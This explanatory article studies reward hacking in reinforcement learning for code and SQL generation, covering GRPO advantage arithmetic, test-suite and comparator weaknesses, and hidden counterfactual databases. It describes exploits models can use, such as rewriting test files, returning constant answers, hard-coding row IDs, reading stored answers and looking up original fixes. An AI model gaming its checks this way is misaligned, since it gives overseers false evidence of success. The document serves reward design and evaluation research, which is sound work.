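# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for code and SQL generation, and how reward design affects it

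## What is being rewarded when a model learns to write code or SQL?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a language model is trained this way to write programs, it writes one, a computer runs it, and an automatic check turns the outcome into a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to produce outputs like the high-reward ones more often. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, because anyone can rerun the check. Reward hacking happens when a model obtains high reward without accomplishing the task its designers intended.

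Automatic checks were appealing partly because they looked hard to cheat. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model on mathematics and programming with rule-based checks. The lab kept learned reward models (networks that predict how good an answer is) out of that stage because it had seen models exploit their weaknesses during large-scale training. Running code is more objective than having a network rate it, but the reward is still a proxy, a score that stands in for success and may not match it.

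### One training step

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query. A training example consists of a question, a schema (the list of tables and columns), a database, and usually a reference query that annotators wrote as the correct answer. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (Kulkarni and Srikumar, 2025) uses questions about athletes, including a request for all the distinct cities where Áron Szilágyi won medals in tournaments held after 2021.

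The model reads the question and the schema and writes several candidate queries, which the database engine runs. A comparator, the rule that decides whether two result tables count as equal, then checks the returned rows against the correct ones. A query whose rows match earns full reward, and one that crashes earns nothing or a penalty. Many systems give partial reward to a query that runs but returns the wrong rows. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a family of SQL models this way, with 16 candidates per question, and runs the reference query alongside each candidate. Kulkarni and Srikumar compare each candidate's result with a stored answer instead, so they don't need to run the reference query.

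That makes supervision easy to provide, since any query with the right result can earn credit, however it is worded. It also relies on an assumption that Kulkarni and Srikumar state explicitly: "if the answer is correct, so is the code". If a query omits the condition on the year, but the database happens to hold no earlier medals for Szilágyi, the query returns the same five cities and earns the same reward as a correct one.

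For code, the training example is a problem statement plus a suite of unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual reward for a program *C* on tests with inputs *I*<sub>j</sub> and expected outputs *O*<sub>j</sub>:

$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

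Here Exec is whatever the program prints or returns when run. A single wrong output makes the reward zero. The same paper notes that the reward is reliable only if the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are correct.

Training on whole software projects works the same way but takes more setup. *The Verification Horizon*, by the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), starts from accepted pull requests on GitHub, which are changes that programmers proposed to a project and its maintainers approved. An automated pipeline separates each change into the fix and its tests, then restores the project to its state before the fix. The model has to repair the project, and a script reports pass or fail. The pipeline keeps a script only if it fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one. This filter is sensible but provides a weak guarantee, because it shows that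 the tests can tell one broken version from one fixed version but gives little evidence that they would catch other wrong fixes a model might produce.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

Most of the work on code and SQL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network of comparable size to predict how well the model ought to do, and judged each output against that prediction. GRPO does away with the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of output *i*, which sets the direction and size of the update, is

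$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the output's own reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage raises the probability of that output, and a negative one lowers it. Clipping limits how far one update can move a probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token (word fragment) in an output receives the same advantage. So if a program earns reward despite a bug, training reinforces the buggy line as much as the correct ones.

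Suppose that in a group of eight programs, two are correct, five fail, and one is a lucky pass, meaning it is wrong but passes because no test covers the case on which it breaks. Each passing program gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing program then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure gets −0.77. A third of the positive advantage in this group goes to a wrong program. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models with groups of eight and also observed that the advantage does not distinguish correct programs from lucky passes in the same group.

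If we add a test that catches the bug, the rewards become two ones and six zeros, so the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The wrong program's advantage drops from +1.29 to −0.58. The two correct programs' advantages rise from +1.29 to +1.73, because they no longer share credit with the wrong one.

The table extends the arithmetic to other groups of eight.

| Outputs paid, out of 8 | Advantage of each paid output | Advantage of each unpaid output | Paid output, without dividing by the standard deviation |
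|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.63 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The top row is concerning because when only one output on a hard problem is rewarded, GRPO gives it the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, even if it passed by luck. In the row for seven rewarded outputs, the one unrewarded output receives a penalty of the same size, even if it is a correct program that the check wrongly rejected.

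Much of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the denominator, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the updates on very easy and very hard prompts. For one success in eight, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the difference at nearly a factor of three, which agrees with the table. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general form, in which GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt with success rate *p* by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and Dr. GRPO weights it by 1. Dropping the denominator weakens the push towards a single lucky pass, but only a change in the reward can reverse it.

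Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the scale of the reward. Kulkarni and Srikumar sample two queries per question and give a bonus of 1,000 points for an exact answer. But whenever the two rewards differ, the formula gives the better query +1 and the worse one −1, whether the difference is 1,000 points or one.

In the last row, all eight outputs earn reward, so every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group's rewards provide no training signal, and the same is true when all eight outputs fail. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, discards both kinds of group and samples more prompts to fill the batch. Once every output in a group passes a flawed check, the reward on that prompt stops reinforcing any wrong programs that passed by luck, but it can't correct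 them either.

### Reward hacking, defined without intent

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It needs two pieces of vocabulary. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs for each prompt. The return of a policy, *J*(π), is the reward it earns on average (with later rewards discounted, if a task runs over many steps). A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

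$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A change of policy from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the success, and that change is the hack.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen, 2 to 1. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it still ignores the kitchen. So a proxy can safely omit something if the omitted part can never outweigh the part it counts.

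This reassurance holds only for limited sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies that may act at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Language models sample at random, and a test suite that accepts even one wrong program is hackable. A model that writes a correct program half the time and a failing one otherwise has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. If it switches to always writing the accepted wrong program, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 0. This example shows only that such a change is possible, and whether training produces it is an empirical question.

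The definition does not mention what the model wants, knows or is trying to do. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single outputs and counts an output as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, whatever the motive. Leaving out motive seems right for this purpose, because the update formula contains rewards and probabilities but no term for motive. An innocent mistake and a deliberate cheat with the same reward therefore receive the same advantage. Intent would also be very hard to establish from the text of a program.

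The form of an output is visible, and it affects which repair will work. An ordinary error is wrong and earns nothing, so training makes it less likely. A lucky pass is also wrong, but it looks like an honest attempt and earns reward because the check lacks the case that would expose it. An exploit has a form that makes sense only as a way to satisfy the check, such as a function that returns the three values the tests expect or an edit that makes the test file report success. More test cases will catch lucky passes, and hard-coded answers too if the model can't see the new cases, but they won't stop a model that can overwrite the test file. Locking the file prevents overwriting but doesn't catch lucky passes.

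Papers define reward hacking differently, which causes some confusion. The Qwen Team uses the term only for active exploitation and counts lucky passes as ordinary false positives (wrong outputs that the check accepts). Khalifa and colleagues count both as hacks. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human behaviour, and hacking means ending up with less true reward than that base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition as *J*<sub>true</sub>(π\*) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub>), where π\* is the policy that scores best on the proxy and π<sub>ref</sub> is the base policy.

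These differences can change whether a run counts as reward hacking. In Zhang's main experiment, the tests rewarded more than a thousand programs that an audit confirmed were wrong, yet the model's success on unseen problems rose two to three points from its starting level. The run contains many hacks if each output is judged separately, but no hacking if the trained model is compared with the starting policy.

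### Five places where a reward can fail

The most obvious weakness in a check is having too few test cases. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, while MBPP+, a later extension, has about 105. A program's behavior on inputs outside the tests doesn't affect its reward. For SQL, comparing rows on one database amounts to a single test.

Partial credit also rewards a model for something other than being correct. Designers add it because a reward for exact answers alone is often too sparse to learn from, as Kulkarni and Srikumar note. With such a reward, a group with no correct answer produces no update under GRPO. But GRPO can magnify partial credit. Suppose all eight queries in a group are wrong, and three of them receive a tenth of a point for running without error. The mean reward is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.0484, so those three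 queries get an advantage of +1.29, the same as if each had received a full point. Yao and colleagues report that finer-grained rewards made their models "lazy", settling for the short-term reward at the expense of correct answers.

A reward can also fail because the reference is wrong. If an annotator misreads the question when writing the reference query, or a test lists the wrong expected output, the check rewards reproducing the mistake and rejects correct work. A less visible version of this problem occurs when the reference returns no rows, because any query that comes back empty, for whatever reason, will match it. Yao and colleagues found such references in many training examples and removed those examples before training.

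The model may also have access to the evaluator or to the answer itself. In Countdown-Code, the model receives both the file it should complete and the test file, and can rewrite either. In the Qwen Team's tasks, a project's version history may contain the commit that fixed the bug, and a model with a network connection can look up the original pull request. Better tests do not help much here, because the model does not have to solve the problem being tested.

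Finally, the written specification may omit part of the task, a problem that arises before any check is applied. The Qwen Team found task descriptions of a few words with no context, others that pointed to private Slack discussions, and tests whose expected output was a typographical error from the original code. It asks separately whether the instruction expresses the intended task clearly enough and whether the tests measure what the instruction asks for. With a mismatch, a model can fail the tests despite following the instructions sensibly, or pass them while ignoring an unwritten requirement.

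### Measuring the gap between score and success

A training curve plots the proxy reward, which can rise even if the model isn't getting better at the task. To find out whether it is, researchers use a stricter check that training never uses, and apply it to the same outputs or to the model's answers on new problems.

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code so that this second check would be exact. The model must combine the given numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file, which the model may have rewritten, reports success. The true reward, which is never used in training, comes from separately checking the model's expression against the original numbers and target. The hacking rate is the share of outputs with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment and reports the gap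 between the two rewards.

The average gap between proxy and true reward can understate how often individual outputs are misjudged. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average proxy reward minus the average true reward equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives (correct outputs that the check rejects). A test suite that wrongly accepts one output in ten and wrongly rejects another one in ten therefore shows no gap, even though it gives the wrong reward to a fifth of outputs. The false-positive share also depends on whether it is calculated over all outputs or only those that earned reward. In the group of eight above, the lucky pass is one in eight of all outputs but one in three of the rewarded ones.

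Ordinary programming problems have no exact true reward, so researchers must approximate it with a larger test suite. Zhang trained two copies of the same model on the same 250 MBPP exercises, rewarding one based on the original tests and the other based on the extra tests of MBPP+, then used extra tests to score both on held-out exercises. The copy trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out exercises, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

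The stricter check also has faults. For 313 of 378 exercises, MBPP+ includes none of the original tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 training outputs from the main model that had earned reward but failed the extra tests, classifying them by written rules that a human adjudicator had signed. Only 47.57% were confirmed as wrong programs, so treating every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the count. The rest included correct programs that a defective extra test rejected, failures on inputs the exercise never allowed, and programs that ran into time limits.

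Some hacks cannot be detected from the final program. If a model finds the original fix online and copies it, the patch is correct and will pass any test of its behaviour. The Qwen Team therefore logs the model's commands, file edits and network access, and reports a "clean resolved" rate next to the ordinary pass rate. The clean rate counts a passing patch as a failure if the log shows such a shortcut. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the true reward now depends partly on how the model produced the patch, so a working patch is no longer sufficient.

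## How can a wrong SQL query earn full reward?

Most SQL rewards rely on execution match, which compares the rows that the model's query and the reference query return on one database. A wrong query can earn full reward by returning the same rows as the reference query, as in the question about Szilágyi's medals.

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, give an example from a model they trained to query a retail database. The question asked how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, and the model counted orders instead. If we fold the joins and filters into one table for brevity, the two queries look like this:

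```sql
-- reference query
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM groceries_2025;

-- model's query
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT order_id) FROM groceries_2025;
```

In the database the model had explored, every grocery buyer had placed exactly one order, so both queries returned 10. In an altered copy, two of the customers had placed a total of five orders, and the queries returned different results.

| | Original database | Altered copy |
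|---|---|---|
| Customers with one grocery order | 10 | 10 |
| Customers with several grocery orders | 0 | 2 (five orders between them) |
| Reference query returns | 10 | 12 |
| Model's query returns | 10 | 15 |
| Do the results match? | Yes | No |

On the original database, both queries return a single cell containing the number 10. No method of comparing these results can distinguish the queries, so the only solution is to run them on different data.

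Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, set out the standard that execution match approximates. If *q*(*w*) stands for the rows that query *q* returns on database *w*, then a model's query *q* is equivalent to the reference *g* only if

$$q(w) = g(w) \quad \text{for every possible database } w$$

No algorithm can decide in general whether two SQL queries are equivalent, so practical checks compare their results on a finite number of databases. Execution match uses only one. Adding databases can only make the check stricter, and an equivalent query will still pass unless the question allows ties that the engine breaks arbitrarily.

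Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of testing on a single database, using Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark with 1,034 development questions. They ran 21 systems' predictions on a much larger set of databases. On average, 6.5% of a system's predictions passed on the original database but failed on the larger set, and for the worst system, 9.0% did. On the most complex questions, the average rose to 11.0%.

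Rai and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight published systems and found that between 8.1% and 14.9% of accepted queries failed on at least one of the extra databases. These percentages look higher partly because they are shares of accepted queries, not of all questions. The worst system had 124 failures among 833 accepted queries, which is 14.9% of those queries but 12% of all 1,034 questions. Rai and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because some failures come from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

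### The rule for comparing rows

Even on a single database, the comparator affects which mistakes earn reward. Suppose the question asks which cities have customers. The reference query uses the keyword DISTINCT to remove duplicate rows and returns Leeds and York. The model's query omits DISTINCT, so it returns Leeds twice and York once.

| Comparator | What has to agree | Does the query without DISTINCT match? |
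|---|---|---|
| Set | Which rows appear | Yes, both results contain Leeds and York |
| Multiset | Which rows appear, and how many times | No, Leeds appears twice in one and once in the other |
| Ordered list | Rows, counts and sequence | No |

Comparing row order makes sense when the question asks for a ranking. Otherwise it rejects correct queries, because a SQL engine can return rows in any order unless the query specifies one. Rai and colleagues compare results as multisets by default and check the order only when the reference query sorts its results.

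Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Think2SQL*, a study of reward design for SQL models, that standard implementations of execution accuracy use set comparison. They add that it wrongly rejects a query that returns the right columns in a different order, because it ignores the order of rows but not the order of values within a row. Their replacement counts repeated rows and sorts the values inside each row before comparing. This seems a clear improvement, though any comparator that ignores column order will also accept a table of football results with the home and away scores swapped.

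Set comparison misses bugs that only add duplicate rows, as Rai and colleagues' tests on 1,814 deliberately buggy queries show. The bug in 203 of these queries was a missing DISTINCT, and set comparison on the original database accepted all of them. Multiset comparison accepted 28.6% of the 203, in cases where the data had no duplicates to reveal the error. For the other twelve types of bug, the two methods accepted the same share of queries.

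At least one public training system has this loophole. *SkyRL-SQL* (Liu, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only about 600 questions to explore a database over several turns before answering. It reported gains of up to 9.2% in execution accuracy over the base model on Spider benchmarks and concluded that "small data and simple rewards suffice". According to Rai and colleagues, its reward compares results as sets, so the model had no incentive to include DISTINCT in a query that lists rows, though this doesn't show that it learned to omit the keyword.

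### Queries that copy the answer

The grocery query was an honest attempt that passed by luck. A model that can run queries before it submits one also has more direct options. Having learned that the answer is 10, it can submit:

```sql
SELECT 10;
```

This matches the reference under every comparator, however large the database. It is also useless as a query, because it will still return 10 after the next customer buys groceries. If the question asks for a list of names, the model can note the row IDs of the right customers while exploring and filter on them:

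```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE customer_id IN (17, 42, 88);
```

Both exploits depend on the model having seen the database that the reward will use. Scoring the final query on other data would prevent most of this while still letting the model explore the database first. Exploration is worth keeping because it is useful, and human analysts also look at the data before writing a query.

Some rewards are weaker than execution match because a model can satisfy them without writing a meaningful query. Rai and colleagues found such a case in *AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Python library for training models that use tools. It has 26 ready-made reward functions, including some for SQL. The exploit was to always answer "yes" and add the condition WHERE 1 = 1, which filters nothing because it is true of every row.

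The test used 360 yes/no questions, 314 of which had the answer "yes". The reference queries scored 3.10 on every question. The padded query also scored 3.10 when the answer was "yes", but −2.0 when it was "no", for an average of 2.45. Under GRPO, the padded query would have no advantage over a correct query for the same "yes" question. But it would score higher than a failed attempt at a correct query, so training would favor padding when the model can't yet write the right query.

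AgentTune's maintainers have since merged a fix from Rai and colleagues that lowers the exploit's score to 2.20. With an optional term that checks the query's result, the exploit scores 1.20 and honest SQL scores 5.10. The fix also repaired a separate bug that made the reward treat every tool result as having no rows. Lyngkhoi and colleagues had designed the library to stop with an error if a reward function fails, because "training against a dead signal is worse than a crash". That safeguard doesn't catch a reward function that runs normally but returns the wrong score.

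### From test suites to hidden copies

Running a query on several databases predates reinforcement learning for SQL. Zhong and colleagues developed it for evaluation, and their main problem was choosing a small set of databases that would expose mistakes, so that each query didn't have to run on thousands of them.

They first made small changes to the reference query to produce variants called neighbour queries, an average of 94 per question. If the reference asks for people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice", one neighbour asks for people over 34, another replaces 34 with 33, and another drops the condition on the name. The "34 or over" and "over 34" queries return different results only if the database contains somebody aged exactly 34, so a set of databases that distinguishes every neighbour from the reference has to test each part of the reference query.

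To find such a set, they generated 1,000 random databases for each schema, mixing random values with constants from the reference query and close variants of them, such as 34 and 35. They then selected databases greedily, keeping one only if it distinguished the reference from a neighbour that the databases already kept could not. The resulting distilled test suite averaged 42 databases per question and distinguished more than 99% of the neighbours from the reference. Most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference. Test-suite accuracy is the share of a model's queries that match the reference on every database in the suite.

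Zhong and colleagues reported that running the reference queries on the full suites took 75.3 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. A single randomly generated database would have given the same verdicts for all 21 systems they had evaluated, so they suggested this shortcut for uses that can tolerate occasional errors, such as training. They warned that, even with the full suites, someone can always construct a query that differs from the reference only in extreme cases. They had never seen a model do this, but they expected to have to check again once researchers began optimising for the metric, as reinforcement learning does directly.

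Random data can also make the check reject a sensible query. In a basketball database, the conditions "team A won" and "team A scored more points" should select the same games, but a random generator may produce a game in which the higher-scoring team lost. Rai and colleagues avoid this by editing a realistic database according to rules instead of filling a new one at random.

The starting point is a synthetic retail database with eight tables. For each question, code makes copies of the database and applies one edit to each copy, targeting the customers, dates or products that the question involves. Some edits change the correct answer, while others preserve it but add rows that would make a particular kind of buggy query return a wrong answer.

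| Edit | Correct answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Add new customers with orders | Changes | Constant answers and many queries with hard-coded row IDs |
| Give existing customers an extra order | Stays the same | Counting orders instead of customers |
| Split payments into two instalments | Stays the same | Joins that count an order once per payment |
| Add cancelled orders | Stays the same | A missing filter on order status |
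| Add outdated records of a customer's tier | Stays the same | Reading an old record as the current one |

Rai and colleagues call these copies counterfactual databases. The model explores the original database but has no access to the copies, which add about a millisecond of processor time per rollout.

Several filters protect correct queries from unfair rejection. The reference query must agree with a separate implementation in pandas, a Python data library, on every database. It must also return the same answer after the rows are reordered, which catches ties and queries that take the "first" row without sorting. The filters also remove questions whose answer is empty or a single zero, since too many wrong queries would return the same result. Each remaining question has at least one database copy that changes the answer and one that preserves it.

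To write the rewards as formulas, let *D*<sub>0</sub> be the original database and *D*<sub>1</sub>, …, *D*<sub>K</sub> the hidden copies, with *K* usually equal to 2. Let *C*<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the model's query matches the reference on *D*<sub>k</sub>, and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary single-database reward and the two counterfactual versions are

$$R_{\text{single}} = C_0, \qquad R_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = C_0 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

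The strict form gives 1 only if the query matches on the original database and every copy. The mean form requires a match on the original and gives the share of copies on which the query matches. A wrong query that matches on the original and on one of two copies therefore earns 1 from the single-database reward, 0 from the strict form and 0.5 from the mean form.

### Auditing the reward before training

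Before training anything, Rai and colleagues scored a fixed set of queries whose correctness they already knew. The set covered 1,302 questions and contained 2,847 correct queries, the 1,814 buggy ones mentioned above, and 2,839 constructed hacks. For the main comparison, they randomly chose one copy that changed the answer and one that preserved it, without checking which bugs each would catch.

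| Databases | Comparator | Buggy queries paid in full | Hacks paid in full | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | Set | 37.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Original only | Multiset | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Original and copies | Set | 27.2% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Original and copies | Multiset | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0 |

The two repairs are more effective together. Switching to a multiset comparison lowers the share of bugs that wrongly earn full reward by 8 percentage points on the original database, and by 10.4 points when the copies are also used. A copy can introduce duplicate rows that the original lacked, but a comparator that ignores duplicates will miss the bugs that those duplicates would expose.

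The collection of hacks held 1,302 constant answers, 1,302 queries that return nothing and 235 queries with hard-coded row IDs. The original single-database reward rewarded every constant answer and every hard-coded query, which together make up 54.1% of the collection. It rewarded none of the empty queries, because the questions with empty answers had already been removed. The original reward therefore failed on every hack that could have worked, and the 54.1% mostly reflects how many empty queries the researchers included.

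With the copies, no constant answer earned full reward. The remaining 1.9% were 54 of the 235 queries that hard-coded memorised IDs (23% of that type). These still earned full reward because the copy had changed the answer without changing the relevant IDs.

They are even weaker against ordinary bugs. The drop from 29.5% to 16.8% is a relative cut of 43%, short of the 50% target that Rai and colleagues preregistered. The changes in a random copy are often irrelevant to the bug. For example, queries that ignored refunds still earned full reward 37.7% of the time, and queries that counted customers who should have been excluded passed 40.0% of the time, the same as before.

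Choosing copies with knowledge of the bugs reduced the share of buggy queries that earned full reward to 1.5%. Rai and colleagues rightly call this an optimistic bound, because the same bugs were used both to select and to test the copies. A fairer test of generality used copies from another generator, which resampled customers, gave some of them new IDs and changed order statuses without targeting known bug types. With those copies, 17.2% of buggy queries and 2.3% of hacks earned full reward, almost the same as with randomly chosen targeted edits, and none of 3,017 correct queries were rejected. This suggests that a designer doesn't have to anticipate every mistake to benefit from hidden copies.

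A simpler option would be to use one larger database. The share of buggy queries that passed on a single database was 29.2% with 50 customers, 0.8% with 500 and 0.24% with 5,000, because a larger database is more likely to contain a row that exposes the bug. To compare the two options directly, Rai and colleagues built one database of 150 customers, the same size as the original and two copies combined. Only 7.8% of buggy queries passed on it, compared with 16.8% for random copies.

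The larger database still gave full reward to every constant answer and every query with hard-coded IDs. The model can look up the answer in a database of any size, and if the reward uses the same database, the stored answer will match. A larger database makes accidental matches less likely, but catching these exploits requires data that the model hasn't seen. The larger size also helps less than the total row count suggests when a question concerns one city or one product category, because the benefit depends on how many rows are relevant to the question.

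The audit assumes the reference query is correct. If the query is wrong, it gives the wrong answer on every hidden copy too, so the copies can't correct for the error. This limits the audit on public data, which Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes as extremely noisy.

### Training on the stricter reward

Rai and colleagues then tested whether the harder-to-fool reward trains a better model. They first taught Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model, the format by having it imitate 353 scripted examples. After this, they trained it with GRPO for 60 steps on 445 prompts, with six rollouts per prompt. Three runs used the single-database reward and three used the mean form of the counterfactual reward, with everything else held equal. The runs within each group had different random seeds, which set the prompt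 order and the randomness of training.

The 331 test questions came from templates that did not appear in training. An answer counted as verified if it matched the reference on the original database and on four new copies. Before GRPO, 9.4% of the model's answers were verified. Averaged over the seeds, this rose to 11.7% after training on the single-database reward but fell to 8.4% after training on the stricter counterfactual reward. The stricter reward therefore did not produce a better model on these questions.

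The individual runs disagree too much to establish that it did harm, however.

| Seed | Single-database reward, verified | Counterfactual reward, verified | Difference | Difference on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

On Spider, test-suite accuracy averaged 29.3% for the counterfactual runs, which used the stricter reward, and 27.8% for the single-database runs. The model scored 29.1% before GRPO, so most of the gap comes from single-database training making the model slightly worse. Rai and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, either.

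In both comparisons, seed 1 reverses the sign, so a researcher who had run only that seed could have reported the opposite conclusion on both tests. If we treat each test question as independent, the retail difference of −3.2 points has a 95% interval of −4.7 to −1.8, which seems conclusive. If we instead treat each training run as the unit, the interval is −13.7 to +7.3 for retail and −3.2 to +6.4 for Spider. These wider intervals are more appropriate for judging a reward, because anyone who trains with it again will get a new run, and results vary between runs.

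Rai and colleagues' explanation is that the two rewards rarely differed during training. In the main runs, 84–88% of rollouts matched on the original database, and only 5–8% of those matches were lucky, so the rewards disagreed on about 5–7% of rollouts.

The training logs from Rai and colleagues support this. When they replayed one run's 240 groups, the single-database reward produced the unequal scores that GRPO needs in only 26 of them, and the mean form did so in 28. A further problem is that the model learned nothing from nearly nine in ten groups under either reward. The training questions were mostly too easy for the model by then, while the test questions were still very hard for it.

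The mean form may also have reduced the difference. Suppose that in a group of six queries, five fail outright and one wrong query matches by luck on the original database and one of two copies. The single-database reward gives that query 1 and the mean form gives it 0.5, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both scores become an advantage of +2.24. Only the strict form, which gives all six queries zero, avoids reinforcing the mistake. Rai and colleagues had chosen the mean form using a rule, fixed before training, that favoured rewards producing more groups with unequal scores.

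A second experiment did use the strict reward, on 36 hard prompts where 89% of the starting model's accepted queries were lucky, so the two rewards differed on many more queries. Under the single-database reward, the share of rollouts that passed only by luck rose from 58.8% in the first ten steps to 72.9% in the last ten. Under the strict reward, it barely changed, from 52.9% to 53.3%. This is the study's clearest sign that a single-database reward can train a model to pass by luck. The result also fits the arithmetic, since the strict reward stops reinforcing wrong queries but can't reinforce a correct one until the model happens to write it.

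Verified accuracy still ended below the starting model's, at 6.3% with the strict reward and 7.1% with the single-database reward, in one run of each. On the easier prompts of the main experiment, lucky passes became rarer even under the single-database reward. A plausible reason is that a correct query earns reward on every prompt, while a buggy habit earns it only when the data happen not to expose the bug. Training would then reinforce the correct habit more over time, if the model already has it.

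Switching to direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, gave no better result. It reached 9.7% with the single-database check used to pick the better output and 8.1% with the counterfactual check.

These results come from one synthetic schema, one small model and 60 training steps. Nearly two-thirds of the test questions concerned superseded records, which no training question covered. Cohere's much larger Command A model verified 81.0% of the test questions from a single prompt without tools, so most of the difficulty came from the small model's limited ability, not the questions. The null result is good evidence that a better audit score does not guarantee better training, but it is weak evidence about a stronger model that trains for longer on questions where wrong queries often earn reward by luck.

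The trained models also did not use the exploits that the copies were best at exposing. Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong attempts from the starting model and the two trained versions, and found no constant answers or other hacks. The mistakes were ordinary, such as using the order date instead of the payment date. The model had been instructed not to hard-code values, which may have helped.

### An exploit planted on purpose

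The model did not find a hack on its own, so Rai and colleagues planted one. They added a table called saved_reports to every database, which held the reference answers to half of that database's questions. The hidden copies kept this table unchanged, so a query that read the stored answer would match on the original database but fail on any copy where the correct answer had changed.

At first, the model did not read the table in any of 360 rollouts. Rai and colleagues therefore added a table lookup to 35 of the 353 scripted examples, after which the model read the table in 16.9% of its test answers. They then ran GRPO from this starting point, once with the single-database reward and once with the strict counterfactual reward.

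Both rewards nearly eliminated lookups, which fell to 2.1% of test answers under the single-database reward and 1.5% under the strict one. The single-database reward had rewarded 39 of the 60 lookups that occurred in training. Reading the table was therefore a valid exploit, but it earned an average of only 0.65, compared with 0.88 for other rollouts. Under the strict reward, none of the 26 lookups in training earned anything.

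Verified accuracy rose from 8.1% to 15.4% under the single-database reward and to 12.9% under the strict one, so the stricter check again showed no advantage. The pilot used one seed per reward, so the gap between the two rewards means little. The fall in lookups is more informative because it happened under both rewards and is easy to explain. Even when the reward has a loophole, a hack spreads only if it earns more reward than the model's other attempts, which is most likely on problems the model can't solve honestly. Rai and colleagues suggest planting the next exploit on such problems.

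Rai and colleagues also audited rewards that give partial credit to queries with the wrong result. These rewards provided more training signal, but they gave the buggy queries an average of 0.65 to 0.66, compared with 0.30 under the single-database reward. The researchers did not train with them, so the audit doesn't show whether the extra signal would have been worth the higher rewards for wrong answers.

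## Does partial credit help a SQL model learn, or give it something easier to maximise?

Rai and colleagues audited partial-credit rewards but did not train a model on them. Several other groups have trained models on rewards of this kind to avoid an all-or-nothing reward's sparsity, which is easy to quantify.

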